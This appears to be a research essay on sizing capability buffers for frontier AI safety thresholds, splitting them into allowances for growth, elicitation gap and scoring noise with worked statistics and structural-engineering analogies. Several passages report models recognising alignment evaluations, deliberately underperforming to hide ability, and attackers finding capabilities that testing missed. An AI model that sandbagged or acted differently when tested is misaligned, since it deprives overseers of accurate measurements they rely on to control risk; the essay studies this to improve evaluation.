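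Other groups measure growth by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. *AI Doubling Rate* reports that this horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November. In six months, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold at the slower rate and 2.8-fold at the faster one.

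The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it with several treatments of the human completion times, and it changed by less than 10% each time. If the doubling time is four months, a 10% error in either direction would put six months of growth between 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI capabilities on cybersecurity tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results marked a new trend or a single jump.

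METR's November update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

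General scores are also an imperfect guide to any one ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2 against that standard, although the two roughly tie on the index.

A more basic objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A buffer of 7 points may therefore be a larger step in dangerous ability at 160 than at 130. Converting points to months makes different measures easier to compare but does not solve this problem.

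### The elicitation gap

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. It expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A fivefold gain would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's original sixfold buffer.

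More recent evidence comes from models that OpenAI offers in standard and "Pro" versions. The Pro versions generally use more computation per answer, but they may differ in other ways too. The table uses Epoch AI's September data.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
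| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

The differences average 1.5 points, or a little over a month of growth, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Each is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but all five are positive. They also tend to increase, so the average may be too low for the next model.

Better elicitation seldom lowers a model's best performance, because users can drop a tool that makes the results worse. The elicitation gap therefore has a bias as well as a spread, and an allowance for it has to cover both the average gap and the spread. If the gaps in the table were normally distributed, an allowance that only 1 model in 20 exceeded would be 1.5 + 1.645 × 1.15, or 3.4 points. Leaving out the average would reduce it to 1.9 points. Structural engineers similarly correct for concrete being weaker in a building than in laboratory specimens,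 and allow for the scatter in its strength separately.

Even 3.4 points could be far too low, because the table compares only versions OpenAI chose to sell. Someone who steals a model could fine-tune it, build special tools for it or spend much more on each task. The potential gain also varies between models. In AISI's simulated network attacks, GPT-4o stopped improving well before 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). For later models, Epoch AI used only runs with 100 million tokens.

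Sometimes a clearer instruction would be enough to raise a model's score. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model has to crash a program through one specified flaw, but Epoch suspects that the instructions do not make this clear enough. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time when a crash through any flaw counts.

Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. When Claude Fable 5 refused a prompt, testers could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded this fallback on about 8% of its tasks. The resulting score reflects what an ordinary customer gets, but it may understate what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

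Trials with people are closer to the danger that a threshold describes, but they have the same problem. In a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the teams reported significant trouble with the products and tools around the model, according to the Anthropic document that Mowshowitz quotes. With better tools, the estimate might have been higher.

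Models may also recognise tests or underperform in them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Scoring noise

A test contains only a sample of the tasks that a tester could have set, and a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

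√(p(1 − p)/n)

Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 40 tasks. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is 7.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 66%.

The formula assumes that success on one task reveals nothing about success on another. Cybench's tasks come from only four competitions, and a model that is good at one organiser's style of puzzle may do well on all of that organiser's tasks. With m tasks in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same cluster, the variance increases by a factor of

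1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each competition supplied ten tasks and the correlation were 0.1, the factor would be 1.9 and the standard error would rise to 10.9 points. The 40 tasks would then be only as informative as 21 independent ones.

Repeating the test removes only part of the noise. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of another 20, all independently. Chance variation between attempts contributes a standard error of 4.7 points and the choice of tasks contributes 6.3, for a combined standard error of 7.9. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from chance variation to 1.5 points but leaves the error from task choice unchanged, for a total of 6.5. Similarly, drilling more cores from the accessible parts of a bridge reveals little about the rest.

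METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how large the noise can be in practice. METR calculates its intervals by resampling at three levels, which takes account of both clustering and repeated runs:

1. Draw families of similar tasks at random, allowing the same family to appear more than once.
2. Draw tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and then attempts at each task.
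3. Recalculate the time horizon from this artificial set of results.
4. Repeat the process many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

The estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or over 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to a test that the model had nearly mastered. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results provide little evidence against a much longer horizon.

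Even this interval leaves out some of the error. METR treated the human completion times as exact, though some came from few attempts and others were guesses. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time would stay the same, because every horizon would change by the same factor, but a threshold set at a fixed number of hours would be in the wrong place.

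### Comparing the quality of the data

The table gives the estimates on the index scale, with months of trend growth in brackets. The noise figure comes from the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8.

| | Growth in six months | Elicitation gap | Noise in one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 points (6 months) | 1.5 (1.3) | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 (2.5) | 1.2 (1.0) | 2.0 (1.7) |
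| Basis | 13 record-setting models | 5 pairs of OpenAI models | Resampled benchmark results |
| Age of data | To September 2026 | Models from April 2025 to April 2026 | September 2026 |

Of the three quantities, scoring noise is the best measured, even where it is large. A developer can calculate most of it from its own results and reduce it by adding varied tasks. Capability growth has a good public record, but it is short and already includes one sharp break.

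The elicitation gap is the least well measured, because no experiment can include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Its standard deviation in the table is small because the comparison was narrow. Anthropic's illustration assumes that effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the fivefold and twentyfold gains that Davidson and colleagues reported equal about 9 and 16 months of progress, compared with little more than one month for the Pro versions.

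The columns also overlap. Five of the 13 models behind the growth trend were Pro versions, so the trend already includes some gains from elicitation, and the scatter around it includes scoring noise. Subtracting the noise variance, as the National Bureau of Standards group did with its strength tests, would reduce the standard deviation for growth from 2.9 to about 2.2 points.

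## A worked split of an AI capability buffer into three allowances

An AI developer could divide its capability buffer much as a structural code divides its safety margin, with separate allowances for noise, the elicitation gap and growth. A model passes its test if

measured score + noise + elicitation gap + growth until the next test < threshold

The sum of the three unknowns corresponds to the load effect in a beam, and the distance from the measured score to the threshold corresponds to the resistance. The developer has to choose a distance that the sum will rarely exceed.

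The numbers below are illustrative, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with six months between tests.

| | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 7 | 3 |
| Elicitation gap | 5 | 4 |
| Noise | 0 | 2 |

The figures for growth and noise are close to the measured values. The figure for the elicitation gap is a guess, set well above the 1.5-point difference between OpenAI's standard and Pro models.

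### Adding the allowances or combining them

The simplest method gives each quantity its own 95% allowance, an amount it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution, this is the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. The allowances are 11.9 points for growth, 11.6 for elicitation and 3.3 for noise, a total of 26.8.

That total is too cautious if the three are independent, because large errors in all of them will seldom coincide. Their sum then has an average of 12 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4² + 2²), or 5.39. The buffer that this sum has a 5% chance of exceeding is

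12 + 1.645 × 5.39 = 20.9

The chance of exceeding 26.8 points would be only about 1 in 330. Adding the separate allowances is correct only if the three errors always rise and fall together.

Sensitivity factors divide the smaller buffer among the three sources. Each source's allowance is its average plus 1.645ασ, where σ is its standard deviation and α, its sensitivity factor, is σ divided by 5.39.

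| | α | Share of variance | Separate 95% allowance | Allowance within the combined buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.56 | 31% | 11.9 | 9.75 |
| Elicitation gap | 0.74 | 55% | 11.6 | 9.89 |
| Noise | 0.37 | 14% | 3.3 | 1.22 |
| Total | | 100% | 26.8 | 20.86 |

If the threshold were at 200, a model could score up to 179.1 and still pass. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the buffer equals about 18 months of progress. The 5% chance applies to a model that only just passes, and it is smaller for models with lower scores.

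Growth and elicitation may not be independent. A better way of connecting models to software tools, for example, could improve the next model and reveal abilities that the last test missed. A correlation of 0.5 between growth and elicitation raises the standard deviation of the sum to 6.40 and the buffer to 22.5. If a developer kept a buffer of 20.9, the chance of exceeding it would be 8.3%.

A stricter target also needs a larger buffer. With independent errors, reducing the chance from 5% to 1% requires a buffer of 24.5 points. The Eurocode target for ordinary buildings, a β of 3.8, would require 32.5 points, which is more than two years of progress.

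### Where research would shrink the buffer

Halving each standard deviation in turn shows which uncertainty costs the most.

| Standard deviation halved | Buffer | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, from 3 to 1.5 | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| Elicitation gap, from 4 to 2 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Noise, from 2 to 1 | 20.4 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, research on elicitation helps most because it would let the developer wait almost two months longer before adding stronger safeguards. Halving the noise would take about four times as many independent tasks and reduce the buffer by only half a point.

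Better elicitation also reduces the average gap, but that adds no margin. If a new technique adds 2.5 points to the measured score and takes 2.5 off the remaining gap, the model is as close to failing as before. The developer gains only from being less uncertain about the remaining gap.

The allowances depend on one another, as Köhler warned about the factors for strength and load. When the elicitation team halves its standard deviation, the exact growth allowance rises from 9.75 to 10.6, although nothing about growth has changed. The developer could avoid this by fixing the sensitivity factors, as the Eurocodes do. Keeping the original three would give a buffer of 18.4 instead of 18.8 and raise the chance of exceeding it from 5% to 6%. Slightly larger fixed factors would cover the difference.

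### The case for separate allowances

A developer that splits its buffer can make a different team responsible for each part. Forecasters would justify the growth allowance with past trends, the testing team would justify the elicitation allowance with experiments, and statisticians would calculate the noise allowance. A team with better evidence would be allowed a smaller allowance, just as a factory with tighter control of its concrete is allowed a lower partial factor.

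Splitting the buffer could also let outsiders see which part lacks support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer that accepts the need for "conservatism" because others may put much more effort into elicitation, but does not justify why its own methods are comprehensive enough. A reviewer cannot tell how much of a single buffer is meant to cover that weakness, but with three allowances the developer would have to justify the elicitation figure separately.

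Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make a similar argument without numbers. They want regulators to require developers to list and defend each assumption behind their tests, including that elicitation is adequate, forecasts are accurate and the gap between the first warning signs and real danger is large enough. Independent experts would review each defense, and development would stop if the defenses were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions. A split buffer would therefore start with at least one allowance based mostly on judgment, as the 1980 live load statistics were.

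### Calibration without a record of safe practice

The American group of 1979 could base its target on existing floors and roofs, but AI developers have no comparable set of accepted designs. If they underestimate growth by 3 points, the buffer is 3 points too small, with no matching error in the target to offset the shortfall.

Unlike structural engineers, developers can check their allowances without waiting for a failure. Each new test shows how far off the last growth forecast was, and retesting an old model with new tools shows how much the original test missed. Both checks work on models with capabilities far below any dangerous level.

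Collecting enough growth errors may take too long. *Declare and Justify* points out that forecasters have no track record yet, and that developers may build only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous. With two tests a year, a developer would need four and a half years to collect nine growth errors, and its estimate of their standard deviation would still be uncertain by about 25%. Pooling results across companies would be faster, though the companies' errors may be correlated.

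### Choosing the target

Nobody has agreed on how often a model may exceed its buffer, and 5% was only a convenient choice for the example. A structural reliability target has a clearer meaning because failure is a specific event, such as a collapse. A model that crosses a capability threshold unnoticed may do no harm or a great deal.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to connect the two. They propose common thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons based on expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year times the chance of success times the harm from each success. With such an estimate, a developer could choose its target much as JCSS does, by comparing costs. Suppose that a model past the threshold would cause an expected $1 billion of harm before the next test. Cutting the chance of this from 5% to 1% would save $40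 million on average, but it would also add 3.7 points to the buffer, so the developer would have to pay for stronger safeguards about three months earlier.

That calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues describe the parameters of their cyber model as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. They also found that companies set ad hoc thresholds. A model could meet OpenAI's description of a high cyber risk, which concerns what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which concerns the resulting harm. Two companies with the same 5% target could therefore accept quite different risks. A split buffer can still show what each target requires, but a regulator would have to set a common target.

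### Sudden jumps and shared errors

Large surprises are very rare under a normal distribution, but AI progress has included several. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, or roughly 8 points. If each six-month period has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing an extra 8 points, the chance of exceeding a 20.9-point buffer rises from 5% to 8.9%. The buffer would have to be 22.8 points to bring that chance back to 5%.

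A developer can size an allowance for jumps like those it has already seen, but not for a jump without precedent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think such jumps are possible. A dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the simpler abilities that were supposed to give warning of it. An undivided buffer would fail too, so this is a reason to have other defences, not a reason to keep the buffer undivided.

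Errors can also affect several developers at once, like a mistake in a shared design rule. Suppose five companies each have a model that only just passes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three models exceed their buffers is about 1 in 860. If the companies all use the same elicitation techniques, so that the same discovery would improve all five models, they share the same elicitation error and the chance is about 1 in 43. Only someone looking at the whole industry, such as a regulator, would see this difference and have a reason to demand a larger elicitation allowance from every company.

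### An uncertain threshold

The calculation treats the threshold as a known point on the index, but a developer has to translate a description into a score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that meaningfully helps an amateur build a biological weapon. Before designing a test, the developer must decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Testers also can't let an amateur try to build the weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about the procedure.

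The obvious remedy is a fourth allowance, for uncertainty in the threshold's position. If that position has a standard deviation of 5 points, the buffer rises from 20.9 to 24.1, and the threshold becomes the largest source of uncertainty. The single-buffer approach has the same problem but doesn't show how large it is.

Adding a fourth allowance does not help if the scale is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI can do and what society can control, then warns that the choice of scales and weights would change both the size of the gap and how fast it appears to grow. A buffer has the same problem when it is measured on a general index but the threshold concerns biology. A developer would need a separate scale and separate statistics for each dangerous ability.

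For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the speed of progress. They would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This threshold has no fixed position on the index, so the three-part sum does not apply directly, and the developer would have to forecast changes in the growth rate.

### Users who search for the gap and models that hide it

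The snow load on a roof does not depend on how weak the roof is, but people who want to misuse a model will look for abilities that testing missed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in a benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

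An allowance therefore has to cover the best technique anyone finds, not a typical one. If ten groups search independently, and the gaps they find average 5 points with a standard deviation of 4, the largest gap will average about 11 points, which is more than the 9.89 points set aside for elicitation. A developer can address this by estimating the largest gap attackers are likely to find, but it would need to know how many will try and how skilled they are.

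The required buffer also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and, as with structures, the tail matters most when the target is strict. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests whose result is the highest level of danger that the AI system demonstrates. This result can fall short of the system's true level but never exceed it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the shortfall follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. With the same average gap of 5 points, the total buffer rises from 20.9 points in the original calculation to 23.3 for a 5% target, and from 24.5 to 31.3 for a 1% target.

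A model that deliberately underperforms could have hidden ability far outside any range that honest testing would suggest, and the developer has no data from which to estimate it. The best response is to look for this directly, as one would for a gross error in construction, instead of adding a few points to the buffer. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked OpenAI for specific assurances, including that the company knew of no reason to think the model especially prone to hiding its abilities, though such an assurance is only as reliable as the developer's own knowledge.

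### The risk of false precision

A buffer of 20.86 points suggests more precision than the guesses behind it support. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, because attackers adapt and nobody can list all the ways these systems might fail. They recommend methods that do not depend on probabilities, such as several layers of defence and systems that switch to a safe state when something goes wrong.

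Developers can use these methods alongside a buffer, but they still have to decide how close to a threshold a model may come. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes how bridge designers handle a similar mixture of knowledge and guesswork. Holtman interprets a safety factor of 3 as a sum of uncertainties. The steel manufacturer can supply good figures for some of them, but others, such as dangerous oscillations in the wind, are much harder to estimate. Engineers settle the harder ones through what he calls a safety culture, a set of shared rules for making decisions when science gives no definite answer.

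A developer can reduce the risk of false precision by rounding the result, publishing the assumptions and showing how the buffer changes under different assumptions. Gutfraind and Bier themselves expect probabilistic methods to become more useful as data accumulate. Developers can collect those data by recording the three errors separately.

### Partial precedents

No published scheme appears to size all three allowances from their uncertainties and combine them to meet a target probability. The European Code of Practice lists similar sources of uncertainty but gives no sizes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers usually set a single buffer, measured in effective compute or months.

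METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came closer. METR first checked whether it might be greatly underestimating the model's capabilities, then projected an upper bound on performance over the next six months. It treated elicitation and growth separately but did not combine them into a buffer with a stated chance of error. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* outlines research that could supply one of the missing inputs. It proposes forecasting how much tools, fine-tuning and similar improvements will add to a finished model, measured as the extra training compute that would have the same effect.

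### A single conservative buffer

The main alternative is to choose one large, undivided margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues for a large margin because developers can't rule out later improvements in the software around a model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) compares such a margin to engineering safety factors, which can be 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures.

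A large buffer is much less sensitive to the assumptions. The table compares buffers of 20.9 and 30 points under the complications described above, each added separately to the original example.

| Assumption | Buffer for a 5% chance | Chance of exceeding 20.9 | Chance of exceeding 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and normal | 20.9 | 5.0% | 0.04% |
| Growth and elicitation correlated | 22.5 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
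| 1 in 10 chance of an 8-point jump | 22.8 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Exponential elicitation gap | 23.3 | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| Uncertain threshold | 24.1 | 11.4% | 0.7% |

The drawback is that stronger safeguards become necessary about eight months earlier. With a threshold of 200, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 would pass with a buffer of 20.9 but fail with a buffer of 30.

When models are far below a threshold, this drawback is small and a single buffer works well. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee says that the company's tests had missed significant ability, but that its models were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to stay low. As models get closer, a developer has more incentive to shrink the buffer, and with a single number it can do so without saying which uncertainty has become smaller. A developer could instead calculate the three allowances and round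 the total up generously, which would keep most of the protection and still show where the number came from.

### More frequent tests

Testing more often also shrinks the buffer, because it leaves less time for growth between tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes that industries sometimes make up for a small safety margin with more frequent inspections. If the developer tests every three months, average growth between tests falls to 3.5 points. Even if the standard deviation of that growth stays at 3, the buffer shrinks from 20.9 to 17.4 points, a larger reduction than halving any one of the three standard deviations would give.

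Frequent testing cannot replace the buffer. Even with no growth between tests, the elicitation gap and noise would require a buffer of 12.4 points. Repeating the same tests also tends to miss the same abilities. If the developer needs three months to prepare stronger safeguards after a model fails, the growth allowance must cover those months no matter how often the developer tests.

Rushed tests may also be worse, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. The split lets us estimate when testing more often is worthwhile. With these numbers, testing twice as often no longer reduces the buffer if rushing raises the standard deviation of the elicitation gap from 4 to about 6.6. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls six months acceptable for now, but would prefer tests of the final model before release once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is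 faster. It acknowledges that such tests delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

A developer could also measure the three sources on different schedules, with thorough elicitation studies twice a year and a light test every month to track growth. If the light test had twice the noise but the elicitation gap stayed the same, the buffer would be 16.7 points.
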